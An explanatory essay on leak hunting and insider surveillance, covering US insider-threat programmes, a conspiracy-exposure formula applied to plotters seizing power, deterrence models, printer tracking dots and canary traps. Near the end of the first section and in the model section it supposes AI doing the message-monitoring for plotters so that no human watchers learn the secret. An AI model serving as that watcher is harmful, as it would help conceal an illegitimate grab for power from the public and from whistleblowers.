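# Leak hunting and staff surveillance: how far they keep insiders silent

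## What leak hunting is and how it could keep people silent

Leak hunting means finding out which member of an organization passed its secrets to an outsider. Governments, armies and companies do it, and many combine it with ongoing surveillance of their staff. They record who opens which file, inspect outgoing mail and mark documents so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. Some agencies also give employees polygraph tests. These organizations want to catch the person responsible, but their larger hope is that everyone else will keep quiet after seeing a colleague go to prison.

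### Leaks, whistleblowing and espionage

A disclosure, broadly defined, gives inside information to people the organization has not authorized to have it, such as journalists, regulators, legislators or the public. A leak is a disclosure made without permission and usually anonymously. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2013) uses a narrower definition of a leak, in which an insider gives confidential information to the media outside any formal process and expects to stay anonymous.

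Asif Rahman's case fits the broad definition better than it fits Pozen's. Rahman, a CIA analyst, printed two top secret documents on October 17, 2024, photographed them and sent them to people who had no right to see them. By the next day, the documents had spread widely on social media. The Department of Justice's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison* (2025) describes the contents only as a foreign ally's planned actions against an adversary, but AFP's *37 months in prison for ex-CIA analyst who leaked docs* (2025) identifies them as Israeli plans for a retaliatory strike on Iran.

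Whistleblowing is disclosing information to expose wrongdoing, but American officials use the word more strictly. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) limits it to lawful disclosures, made to an authorized recipient by someone who reasonably believes that the information shows wrongdoing. *What Is Whistleblowing?*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, explains that authorized recipients are people able to correct the wrongdoing and that nobody outside government qualifies. An example of such a disclosure is the complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine that an intelligence official filed with the intelligence community's inspector general in August 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2021) reviews the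 legal issues that complaint raised.

An employee who gives a newspaper proof of a crime is only a leaker in official usage, but in ordinary speech is both a leaker and a whistleblower. The ordinary usage is better for thinking about abuses of power, because the people who run the official reporting channels may answer to the people committing the abuse.

Espionage is disclosure to a foreign power or its agents. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold Moscow the names of Soviet officials who were secretly working for the United States, and he spied for about nine years before his arrest in 1994. A spy wants the disclosure to stay hidden, while a leaker usually wants the information published, and publication starts the hunt. American law blurs this difference. As Pozen explains, section 793 of the federal criminal code, which began as part of the Espionage Act of 1917 and carries up to ten years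 in prison, covers much conduct that looks nothing like classic spying. Agencies blur it too, because they use the same equipment to watch for spies and leakers.

### Four ways in which surveillance can reduce disclosure

The most direct way is to block the information before it reaches an outsider. For example, a mail filter can hold back a message with a protected file attached, and a computer can be set to prevent copying to a memory stick. Blocking works on files, but it does little about paper and phone cameras, as Rahman's case suggests, and nothing to stop people from repeating what they remember. This last gap matters more for the existence of a plot, which someone can reveal in one spoken sentence, than for the design of a missile, which takes many pages to convey.

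Tracing means working out who made a disclosure after it has happened. Investigators moved fast against Rahman. A grand jury indicted him 21 days after he printed the two documents, and the FBI arrested him five days later. But the documents had been public since the day after he printed them. Because tracing starts after a secret is out, it can protect only secrets that haven't leaked yet, and only by frightening other people out of leaking or removing the source's access to the files.

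Fear of this kind is deterrence, meaning that people stay silent because of the penalty they expect for speaking. The officials who announced Rahman's sentence plainly meant to deter others. The local US attorney called the case a "stern warning", and an FBI assistant director addressed his own warning to everyone with a security clearance. The strength of the deterrent is the penalty multiplied by how likely the potential source thinks it is. Even an excellent tool therefore deters only people who have heard of it, and one that hardly works may still silence people who believe in it.

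For most of the past century, American officials had little reason to think prosecution for leaking was likely. Pozen counted roughly a dozen criminal cases over leaks to the media in the 96 years after the Espionage Act, eight of them under President Obama. He accepts only in part the usual explanation, that leakers are hard to identify and hard to try without revealing more secrets. He thinks senior officials also tolerate leaks because they benefit from them, and keep order mostly through informal sanctions. If he is right, the long history of government leaks is weaker evidence than it seems of what a determined leak hunter could achieve.

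The remaining way is to remove people thought likely to speak, by dismissing them, transferring them or locking them out. Removal can follow tracing. According to the Department of Justice, Rahman repeatedly took and passed on classified documents during 2024 and continued into November, so his arrest probably kept secret whatever he would have printed next. Removal can also come before any disclosure, based on screening, which means testing or monitoring many people, most of them innocent, to find the few who leak or may leak. An employer needs much less proof to remove someone than a prosecutor needs to convict them. Pozen notes that American courts give the executive almost complete discretion to revoke a suspected leaker's security clearance, and losing a clearance ends a job in an intelligence agency.

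### The tools

An access log is a record of who opened, copied, printed or sent which file, and when. It is the main tool for tracing leaks because it can shrink the list of suspects from everyone with a clearance to the few who opened the document that later appeared in print. Printer dots help trace paper copies. Many colour laser printers add a faint pattern of yellow dots to each page, which encodes the machine's serial number and often the date and time. In a canary trap, the owner of a text gives each recipient a slightly different version, so the owner can tell from a published copy whose version was leaked.

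Data-loss prevention software inspects outgoing files and messages and blocks or reports those that match protected content. Behaviour analytics software builds a profile of each employee's usual activity and flags departures from it, such as an analyst printing files from another department at midnight.

Message monitoring, in which people or programs read staff email and chat, can find more than leaks. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced an investigation of the intelligence agencies' secure chat platforms. Government Executive's *US spy chief probing classified chat rooms to pursue leakers* (2025) reports that the search targeted both leakers and conversations that her office considered obscene or unprofessional. A month earlier she had said that she had fired more than 100 intelligence officers over such conversations.

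A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying changes these responses. Agencies use it to test suspects and also require it as a routine condition of employment.

### How insider-threat programmes became routine in the United States

Agencies had guarded against spies for decades, but the present system of monitoring dates from 2010, when WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, released a vast quantity of American military and diplomatic files. Their source was Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst who had ordinary authorized access to the networks that held them. According to the White House's *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks* (2011), the National Security Staff then set up a committee to review how agencies handled classified information. Agencies also began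 to restrict removable media, verify more strictly who was logging on, limit each person's access to what the job required, and improve their audit records. The restrictions on media can block leaks, the identity checks and audit records help trace them, and narrower access shrinks the circle of people who know enough of a secret to expose it.

President Obama made the arrangement permanent on October 7, 2011, when he signed the White House's *Executive Order 13587* (2011), which requires every agency that operates or uses a classified computer network to run an "insider threat detection and prevention program". The order also created an interagency task force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it a year to write binding minimum standards. Obama issued the standards about six weeks late, on November 21, 2012. His covering memorandum, *National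 Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (Obama, 2012), listed espionage, violence against the government and unauthorized disclosure as the threats to counter.

The standards themselves form part of the task force's *National Insider Threat Policy* (2012), which gave agencies 180 days to establish a programme. A programme must have:

- a senior official in charge, who reports to the agency head every year;
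- the technical means to monitor what users do on all classified networks;
- a central team that combines those data with other records, including polygraph reports, travel and financial disclosures, print logs and personnel files;
- a signed agreement from every cleared employee, accepting that the agency may monitor their activity and use it against them, and a banner on the network to remind them;
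- training within 30 days of arrival and every year afterwards, covering how to spot a suspicious colleague and how to report one.

The National Insider Threat Task Force's more recent *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) requires monitoring software on any device that holds national security information to be able to log keystrokes, capture the full content of email and chat, take screenshots, copy files as the user handles them, and raise an alert when activity matches a preset trigger. The personnel records that the task force considers useful include complaints about lateness, mental health records and equal opportunity complaints. Including equal opportunity complaints is odd, since an employee who files one is alleging wrongdoing by the employer.

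Under the guidance, employees must know that the agency is watching, which is why it uses banners and signatures. But the task force wants the monitoring plan itself classified, with only a few people knowing all of it. This combination makes sense if the aim is to frighten staff, because they know that triggers exist but cannot learn how to avoid them. The surveillance relies on colleagues as well as software. The task force observes that in past espionage cases co-workers had noticed something and said nothing, sometimes for fear of looking like a "snitch", and it hopes that training will turn the workforce into an early warning system.

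Section 7(e) of Obama's order forbids the bodies it created from deterring or detecting disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, and the task force tells agencies to involve whistleblower protection officials when they plan a programme. A presidential directive of 2012 also gave intelligence employees their first specific protection against reprisals for a complaint, according to the Congressional Research Service. These rules restrain the people who use the tools, but an access log shows only that an employee opened a file, not whether she meant to sell it, publish it or take it to the inspector general. The exemption also covers only disclosures made through lawful channels, so it does not protect an official who takes evidence of a crime to the press.

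An early fact sheet from the National Insider Threat Task Force put the number of departments and agencies affected at more than 70, and by 2024 the task force had assessed more than 97 against its 26 standards. These assessments measure whether an agency has the required parts in place, not whether fewer secrets escape. Edward Snowden's disclosures from the National Security Agency appeared in June 2013, weeks after the 180 days ran out. That was too early for a fair test, but it shows that a policy on paper guarantees little. Writing about personnel security in general, the security researchers Martin and Mercer (2025) say in *I'm Sorry Dave* that many established practices have limited empirical support.

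### A secret that many people must keep

An agency protecting an informant's identity, a company protecting a design and an official concealing a crime can all buy the same software. If it keeps insiders silent, it protects the agency's and the company's legitimate secrets, but it also helps the official hide the crime from the public.

The worst case is a would-be usurper, a person or small group planning to seize or keep power illegitimately. Such a plan normally needs many people, including officers to give orders, technicians to run communications and officials to look away. Any of them could expose it, so the risk rises with each person added. This risk protects everyone else because it pushes plotters towards groups too small to carry out the plan. The question is whether monitoring could lower the leak rate, meaning each member's chance of disclosing the secret in a given year, enough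 for plotters to safely involve many more people.

It is unclear whether leak hunting would work better for a usurper than for a government agency. An agency with thousands of secrets can lose one and make an example of the leaker, but a usurper has one secret that matters, and tracing its source after the newspapers have it may be no use. The threat of punishment also depends on the plotters still being in a position to punish, so a disclosure that brings them down removes the danger to the person who made it. However, a usurper need not respect section 7(e), prove anything to a jury, or worry about dismissing ten loyal people to get rid of one doubtful one. Analysts who read the plotters' messages will sooner or later understand the plot and become insiders who could leak it themselves, unless AI can do the reading in their place.

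## What a simple model says about watching a circle of insiders

Whether monitoring would let plotters take in more people depends on how many already know the secret and how likely each of them is to disclose it. Suppose that every member of a circle has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. One member then stays silent for the year with a probability of 99%, and two members both stay silent with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Each further member and each further year brings more multiplication by 0.99. For N people with leak rate p, the chance that all of them keep quiet for t years is therefore (1 − p) raised to the power Nt. When p is small, this is very nearly exp(−pNt), where exp(x) means the constant 2.718 raised to the power x. The chance of exposure, L, is the rest:

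L = 1 − exp(−pNt)

The mathematics is standard, but Grimes (2016) was apparently the first to apply it to conspiracy theories, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to show that the hundreds of thousands of people needed to fake the moon landings could not have kept quiet for long. His model includes both deliberate and accidental disclosures, leaves out discovery by outsiders, and assumes that a single leak ends the conspiracy.

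That last assumption is doubtful, because many disclosures fail. Frederic Whitehurst wrote his superiors at the FBI hundreds of letters about unsound forensic tests between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Strictly, the formula should use the rate of disclosures that somebody acts on, which is lower than the leak rate. The formula also treats people as independent. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) instead models Britain's health service with colleagues who choose whether to support, defect from or eliminate the person who reports.

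### Grimes's correction and the trouble with his leak rate

The formula holds only while the size of the circle stays constant. Grimes also modelled circles that shrink as members die or disappear, but his curves for the total chance of exposure rose for some years and then fell. This is impossible, because an exposed secret can't become secret again. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out the error three days after publication. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the faulty equation with one that adds up the risk as the circle changes: L = 1 − exp(−∫φ(t)dt), where φ(t) is the yearly risk from everyone still in the circle at time t. The results for constant circles did not change.

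Under the corrected equation, a plotter gains little by removing people, because a purge can lower future risk but can't undo the risk the plot has already run. Grimes doubted that a purge would reduce even future risk by much, because removals would spread panic among the rest. He tried assuming that each survivor's leak rate grows as fast as the circle shrinks. The purge then gains nothing, since half as many people, each twice as likely to talk, pose the same total risk.

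The critics' more serious complaint concerns p. Grimes estimated it from three secrets that insiders exposed: PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme; the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis; and the FBI's forensic tests. For each, he took a headcount and the years until exposure, assumed that the chance of exposure was at least 50% by then, and solved for p. The last column below applies each estimate to a plot that must last five years with at most a 5% risk of exposure. Grimes calculated only the PRISM figure, and the other two follow from the same formula.

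| Secret | People | Years | Leak rate per person per year | Largest circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million | about 2,500 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million | about 2,400 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | about 40 |

An answer that could be 40 or 2,500 is little help in judging how large a plot could grow. Martin Robbins, a science writer, objected in the discussion on the journal's site that nobody could extract a general value from three cases when one was over 50 times the others. In a later article, *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) pointed out that the PRISM headcount is the NSA's entire workforce, although perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew of the programme. The estimate of p rises in proportion as the headcount falls, so it would be 100 times higher if 300 people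 knew. Robbins also noted that the sample contains no small circles and, inevitably, no secrets that stayed secret.

Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest of them. This is a fair defence of the paper's original purpose. Grimes deliberately picked high headcounts to give the conspirators their best case, and if a moon hoax collapses even then, the argument against it is strong. But a deliberately low p doesn't show the leak rate a real plotter would face. It isn't a safe lower limit either, because Grimes drew it only from secrets that got out, which he concedes could bias it upwards. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the same best-case figure, so it adds no evidence about the leak rate. The formula is still useful for its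 arithmetic, provided its inputs aren't treated as measurements.

### The largest circle a plotter could risk

A would-be usurper would use the formula backwards. He decides what risk of exposure he can tolerate and solves for the number of people:

N = −ln(1 − L) / (pt)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose he accepts a 10% risk over two years of preparation. The table shows how many people he could include at different leak rates, and how many places would remain if 20 human watchers, who must know the secret to guard it, took up part of the circle. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

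| Leak rate per year | Largest circle | Places left after 20 watchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | none |
| 0.5% | 10 | none |
| 0.2% | 26 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 52 | 32 |

If monitoring cut the leak rate from 1% to 0.1%, the circle could grow from 5 people to 52, but 20 of them would be watchers, leaving 32 to work on the plot. A small improvement wouldn't help. Halving the leak rate, for example, would double the permissible circle to ten, which is too few to include all the watchers. The rate would have to fall by about three quarters before there was room for anyone else. If software could do the watching without anyone else learning the secret, all 52 places would be free.

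The watchers may not leak at the same rate as everyone else, and the formula can allow for this because individual leak rates add up. Keeping the risk of a leak over two years to 10% means keeping the combined rate to about 5.3% a year. Fifty-two people at 0.1% each would nearly reach that limit, and so would a single person at 5%. A plotter who could identify that one person would gain more than by frightening the other 51 a little more, which is one reason organizations want to find likely leakers in advance.

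The number of insiders a plot can have also depends on time exactly as it depends on the leak rate. Cutting the preparation from two years to two months would allow 63 people even at the original 1% leak rate with no monitoring. A plotter can get a similar effect by telling most participants late, or never telling them enough to understand what they are doing. A technician who believes she is testing a communications shutdown joins the circle only when she realizes what the test is for. Grimes accepts that such compartments might work in some political conspiracies, but rejects the idea for scientific ones, where outsiders would check the data. Surveillance therefore helps a plot most when many people must understand the plan for a long time.

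### When an insider decides to speak

The formula takes the leak rate as given, but leak hunters try to change it by changing what an insider expects to happen if she speaks. The following condition is home-made and comes from no published source. An insider speaks if

V > q × k × S

V is the value the insider puts on speaking, whether her motive is conscience, revenge or the hope of a pardon. S is the penalty, measured on the same scale. The chance that the punisher identifies her is q, and the chance that he is still in power afterwards and able to punish her is k. All four are her own estimates, so even a bluff can raise q.

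*When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026), a cryptography paper on deterring collusion, gives a similar condition. A fine deters a coalition that cares only about average outcomes if and only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is at least as large as the biggest gain from leaking. The paper treats the fine and the chance of detection as fixed in advance. That suits a government agency, which will still exist after almost any leak, so k is close to 1 and can be left out. A usurper can't fix k in advance, because the leak itself may remove him from power.

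For example, an insider might value speaking at 30 and face a penalty of 100, with an even chance of being identified. In an agency, which is certain to survive her disclosure, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 1 × 100 = 50, so she stays silent. If she would instead expose a plot, and the plotters had only a one-in-five chance of surviving the disclosure, the expected penalty would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, and she would speak. Perfect tracing would raise it only to 20, still below 30. To silence her without better tracing, the plotters would need a penalty above 300. More damaging evidence lowers k, the chance of surviving the disclosure, so deterrence is weakest against the disclosures that the plotters most need to prevent.

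This weakness is smaller when an insider can report only one odd order or unexplained payment. Her report may embarrass the plotters without stopping them, and they will still be there to punish her. The same holds if nobody believes her, or if the official she tells is part of the plot. Once a usurper has taken power, k rises sharply, because a newspaper story is much less likely to remove him. An insider who has committed crimes for the plot has a further reason to keep quiet, because its collapse could put her in prison too. That lowers V, unless she expects clemency for coming forward first.

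As with the agency, an employer usually survives when an employee reveals an illegal surveillance programme or a dangerous product, and it keeps its lawyers and its control over careers. The condition therefore implies that leak hunting suppresses reports of ordinary wrongdoing about as well as it protects legitimate secrets, and that it works less well for a secret whose exposure would end the power of the people keeping it.

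Better tracing also has a limit, because q can't exceed 1. The expected penalty can therefore never exceed k × S, and anyone who values speaking at least that much will speak at any q below 1. Edward Snowden is an example. Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues (2020) observe in *Snitches Get Stitches* that his knowledge of surveillance let him reveal his identity on his own terms. Whitehurst also did little to hide who he was, since he wrote letters to his own superiors. Threatening to identify such people doesn't deter them. The punisher can stop them only by making the penalty worse, blocking the disclosure or keeping them away from the secret.

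Even a few people whom tracing can't reach limit how far the leak rate can fall. A rate of 1% means that in a typical year one member in a hundred has both the motive and the opportunity to speak, and lowering it to 0.1% means silencing nine out of ten of them. If tracing can't reach a third of them, the rate can't fall below about 0.33%. The largest circle is then 15 people, fewer than the 20 watchers in the example.

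The size of the circle can affect q. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues read the case files of Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity, and found that usually only a small group could have been the source, and sometimes only one person. In a circle of five, there are few suspects even before anyone opens an access log. In a circle of 52, each member has more people to hide among, so q falls and p rises as the circle grows, unless the tracing tools are good enough to compensate. The exposure formula holds p constant, so it probably underestimates the risk of exposure for large circles.

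A usurper might give up on tracing leaks and threaten to punish everyone if the secret gets out. He then wouldn't need to identify the leaker, but members would have less reason to stay silent, because a loyal member would be punished for someone else's disclosure. If she suspects that a colleague is about to talk, she may do better to talk first.

### Blocking and resentment

Adding blocking to the same home-made model has two effects. If a filter stops a share b of all attempted disclosures, the effective leak rate falls to p × (1 − b), so stopping half of them doubles the largest circle. Blocking also changes k, because a disclosure that never reaches an outsider leaves the plotters in power, probably with a record of whose account sent the message.

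If the plotters block half of all attempts and identify everyone they block, the insider who values speaking at 30 has an even chance of being heard, which is worth 15 to her. If she gets through, she faces the same expected penalty of 10 as before, and if she is blocked, she faces the full penalty of 100, so her expected penalty is 55. She therefore stays silent, although perfect tracing after publication would not have stopped her. Wherever blocking works, it is a better tool for a usurper than tracing. But to block speech as well as files, the plotters would have to control where she goes and whom she meets, which is much harder to hide than software on an office computer.

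Monitoring can also make people angry, and anger raises V. It may give an insider a grievance she didn't have before, or convince a wavering member that the leaders distrust her and have something to fear. If monitoring silences a share s of the people who would have spoken but multiplies the number of people who want to speak by r, the new leak rate is

p × (1 − s) × (1 − b) × r

With no blocking, monitoring that silences half of the would-be speakers but also doubles their number leaves the rate of speaking unchanged. If it silences nine out of ten but triples their number, the rate is 0.3%, compared with 0.1% if their number had not grown, and the largest circle is 17 instead of 52. The newly resentful may also be harder to deter than the existing would-be speakers, since some of them will now value speaking above k × S. Experiments are needed to test whether surveillance breeds resentment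 on this scale.

Dismissing a resentful insider is especially dangerous for a plotter, because she still knows his one important secret after she leaves. She remains in the circle, but now she has a new grievance and may be monitored less than before.

### Two formal models of whistleblowing and retaliation

The condition above reduces everyone except the insider and her punisher to a few probabilities. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, computer scientists at Cambridge, give the other participants separate roles. Alice has evidence against her boss and may take it to Duncan, a reporter. Tom, who represents both the boss and the allies who intimidate people for him, tries to suppress the story and punish her. Harry is a regulator or other protector with real power. The World is the public, whose reaction nobody can predict with certainty.

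Alice moves first. If she says nothing, she and Tom both score zero. If she approaches Duncan, he trusts her with probability w. Tom may manage to stop him before publication, for instance because Duncan contacts the boss to check his facts. Otherwise Duncan publishes, and one of three things happens:

- The World sides with Tom, and the story sinks whatever he does.
- The World sides with Duncan, and Tom can't suppress the story.
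- The World stays neutral, and Tom can suppress the story if he pays the cost of censorship.

Tom then decides whether to pay a further cost to find out who Alice is. If the story survives, Harry shields her with probability z. Working backwards gives the solution, starting with Tom's decision whether to hunt for Alice, then his decision about censorship, and finally Alice's choice. She leaks only if her average payoff over all these branches is above zero.

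In the model, Tom chooses whether to pay to trace Alice, and he won't if the hunt costs more than it gains him. Making Alice harder to find can therefore protect her even if a determined search would succeed. Cheaper tracing tools weaken this protection. Harry's protection can partly substitute for a low k, since it can prevent punishment after Tom has found her. The paper treats the Russian government as Harry in Snowden's case because it gave him asylum. The model doesn't include Tom's fall from power as such, although a plotter's fall would be the most important outcome for an insider in a coup.

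The need for Duncan's trust creates a dilemma that the simpler condition leaves out. Alice can describe a plot without leaving a trace on any office system, but a reporter has little reason to believe a stranger with an extraordinary story. Documents would convince him, but they can be traced through access logs and hidden marks. A usurper could make this worse by feeding journalists false stories about a coup until they distrust the true one. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues warn editors about bogus sources sent to discredit them, and they consider ways of establishing trust the least researched part of the problem.

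The game's payoffs are symbols without measured values, so the model can't predict how many people will leak. Its main lesson is that the outcome depends on institutions and public opinion as much as on anonymity. The paper's example is Harvey Weinstein, the film producer whose lawyers and money helped keep accusations of sexual abuse quiet for some thirty years. Dozens of women came forward after the *New York Times* reported on him in 2017, when they had no more anonymity than before but could expect people to take them seriously.

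Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study an informant who can report to an authority, such as an inspectorate, that can intervene but can't verify the report. If the authority acts only on reports, any intervention reveals that the informant reported, so the wrongdoer doesn't need technical tracing. He can threaten to retaliate against her if inspectors arrive. The threat keeps her silent, so no inspectors come and he never has to carry it out.

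As a remedy, Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose that the authority make its response less informative by sometimes intervening without a report and sometimes not acting on one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors visit 30% of the time when the informant stays silent and 60% of the time when she reports. Reporting now raises her risk of retaliation by 30 percentage points instead of 100. The wrongdoer's threat also becomes harder to sustain, because to keep it credible he must punish her after many visits she didn't cause. To protect her, the authority has to make some wasted visits and leave some true reports without follow-up. Researchers have since tried a related idea, deniable reporting, in the field.

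The informants in the two models need different defences. Better encryption or a safer way of contacting a newspaper would help Alice against Tom, but it would not protect an informant whose identity becomes obvious when inspectors arrive. That informant needs an authority that makes some visits at random. In a plot to seize power, random visits matter most early on, when an inspection might uncover an unauthorized weapons store and remove one officer from his post but leave his superiors in place to retaliate. If the intervention would arrest the leaders themselves, k is already low and the informant has less need of cover. The authority can then act on her report at once, if it is willing to rely on one person's word.

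## Hidden marks in documents: printer dots, altered copies and tracing codes

Colour printers automatically add some of the hidden marks that make a leaked document traceable. Organizations add others by planting small differences in the copies they hand out. Either kind can raise q, the chance of identifying the insider, but only if the leak hunter obtains the leaked copy or a good image of it.

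### Yellow dots on printed pages

Xerox and Canon developed printer dots in the mid-1980s to calm fears that people would use colour copiers to counterfeit money. The public learned about them only in 2004, when Dutch authorities used them to trace counterfeiters. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, decoded the dots on Xerox DocuColor machines. Its researchers compared test pages sent in by supporters, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. They also printed the same page repeatedly on one machine. Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* reports that the right-hand part of the pattern stayed the same while other parts changed slightly each time, as one would expect if the dots recorded a fixed serial number and the time of printing.

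The pattern is a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, which the printer repeats across the whole page. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains how to read it. The top row and the left-hand column only catch errors, and each of the other 14 columns holds one binary number. The seven rows below the top one are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the number is the sum of the rows that contain a dot. *Machine identification codes of color laser printers* (Arora, Sarin and Puri, 2025) gives an example in which the minutes column has dots in the rows worth 32, 16, 4 and 2. They add up to 54, so the page was printed at 54 minutes past the hour. Other columns give the hour and the date, and three or four columns give the serial number, two digits at a time. Serial number 00654321 appears as 00, 65, 43 and 21.

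As an error check, the printer adds dots to the top row and left-hand column so that every column, and every row except the top one, contains an odd number of dots. An even count means the reader has missed a dot or seen one that isn't there. If one row and one column have even counts, the mistake is where they cross.

The printer dots are about a tenth of a millimetre wide and hard to see in white light, but they look black under blue light, and a magnifying glass helps. Each grid of dots covers a few square centimetres and can fit on a page more than a hundred times, so a fragment of the page may be enough to read the code. Xerox had indicated that only the US Secret Service could read it. A handful of researchers with a microscope then read it too, so any organization with an ordinary scanner could probably trace its own staff this way.

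The largest study of other makes comes from the Technical University of Dresden, whose *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) reports a sample of 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) reports that the team found four previously undiscovered patterns, which hold 48, 64, 69 and 98 bits. But the abstract of *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents*, by Richter, Escher and colleagues (2018), reports only one new pattern, so four is probably the total they identified. The team studied the dots because other forensic methods, which look for accidental quirks in the print, can mostly identify only the printer's model.

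According to The Register, the Dresden team saw no codes on Brother, Samsung or Tektronix machines. But EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* records yellow dots on two Brother models, so the brand is a poor guide. EFF warns that a "no" on its list means only that nobody saw yellow dots. Documents EFF obtained from the US government describe a later generation of marks, which EFF believes work by slightly moving dots the printer would have printed anyway.

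Not every code includes the time. dys2p's *Revealing Traces in printouts and scans* (2022) describes tests on a Canon machine for public use in a Leipzig shop. The testers found 18 dots in what they took to be a 16 by 32 grid. The pattern stayed the same whatever the date, time or content of the page, so it probably holds only the serial number. It appeared on colour prints and colour copies but not on pages printed in black alone. The testers also examined 200 documents received from 200 companies, associations and public bodies, and found codes on 32. The results table shows codes on 29 of about 46 colour pages and 3 of the roughly 150 that looked black and white. Some of the colour pages without a code may have come from inkjet printers, which, as far as EFF knows, don't deliberately print their serial numbers.

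Arora and colleagues tested 96 more recent printouts from Delhi, half from Xerox machines and half from HP. They could read the time on the Xerox pages. The HP pages also had a repeating pattern of dots, but the researchers couldn't decode it. Such a pattern might still identify a machine if investigators can print a test page on it and compare the dots. The researchers call their method conclusive but report no error rate.

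EFF has said since 2017 that all recent colour laser printers probably leave some kind of tracking code. A potential source who believes this will assume that investigators can trace any colour printout, so the dots may deter people from leaking even when their printouts carry no readable code.

### From a machine to a person

The dots on a page from a DocuColor printer identify the printer and the minute the page was printed. Seth Schoen of EFF told Tom's Hardware that with two such pages, he could tell whether they came from the same printer and which was printed first. The dots don't identify a person, so if forty people share the printer, investigators also need a print log showing which account sent which job and when. The security researcher Rob Graham said in the Los Angeles Times (2017) that the NSA can match the dots on a page to the employee who printed it because it logs every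 print job. News reports often say the dots exposed Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who leaked a secret report, although EFF noted that the affidavit supporting her arrest didn't mention them.

With a good log, investigators can use the time encoded on the page to narrow forty suspects' print jobs to one. If the code contains only a serial number, as on the Leipzig Canon, any colour job printed on that machine before the leak could be the source, unless the log also records what each job contained. If it does, investigators may not need the dots, because they can search the log for everyone who printed the leaked document. This also works for black-and-white pages.

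The printed time comes from the printer's clock, which may be wrong. A scanned file that dys2p made during its tests in 2022 carries a date in December 2004 because the machine was set to that date. The account used to print a page may not belong to the leaker, since a colleague may have used an unlocked computer or taken the page from the tray. If the source made a colour copy, the copy may carry the copier's code and lead investigators to a different machine.

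Investigators can use printer dots to identify insiders who misuse their access as well as whistleblowers. In one case that dys2p mentions, the dots helped identify who in the Berlin police's state security department had sent 42 people threatening letters containing internal police information. Richter, however, developed his software partly to protect employees who want to reveal misconduct in companies and government bodies.

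### Canary traps

Printer dots show which machine printed a page, but every page from that machine has the same serial number. In a canary trap, each recipient gets a slightly different version of the document, so the owner can match a leaked copy to its recipient, provided they kept a list of who received which version.

The owner needs only a few differences in wording to give each recipient a unique version. One sentence with two possible wordings divides the recipients into two groups, and a second such sentence divides each group again, so k two-way choices produce 2^k versions. Ten choices give 1,024 versions, enough for 1,000 recipients to have one each. Six choices give 64, enough for the 52 plotters in the earlier example.

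These numbers assume that the whole text comes out. If a newspaper quotes a passage with only four of the ten choices in it, 1,000 suspects shrink to about 63. In Tom Clancy's 1987 novel *Patriot Games*, which coined the term "canary trap", the hero makes 96 numbered copies of a report, with six versions of each summary paragraph, and keeps the prose lurid so that reporters will want to quote it word for word. He expects quotations from two or three paragraphs to identify the leaker. Two wouldn't always be enough, because they allow only 36 combinations for 96 copies, but three allow 216.

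Marks hidden in the wording are the most durable, because they survive when someone photographs, retypes or reads out the text. The owner can use synonyms, change the order of a list or add an optional comma. Spacing can also carry a mark, such as one or two spaces after a full stop or a line moved by a fraction of a millimetre, which shows in a photograph if the image is sharp enough. Look-alike characters are harder to notice. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most typefaces, but computers store them as different characters. This kind of mark survives copying and pasting but is lost when the text is printed.

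Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by varying the spacing in an email to employees. The copies looked identical, but each had either one or two spaces between sentences, in a pattern that formed a binary code. This is Musk's own account, so it is better evidence that companies use the method than that it works reliably. The film industry similarly marks each print it sends to cinemas with its own pattern of dots in several frames, so a distributor can trace a pirated recording to the cinema that showed the film.

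Screens and sound can also carry marks. A screen watermark is a faint pattern, laid over the whole display, that encodes the account and the time. An employee who photographs the screen to avoid the mail filter and the print log therefore also captures the code for her account. An audio watermark slightly alters the sound of a call in a different way for each listener, so that a recording can be traced to the line it came from. Unlike printer dots, both work even when the source never prints anything.

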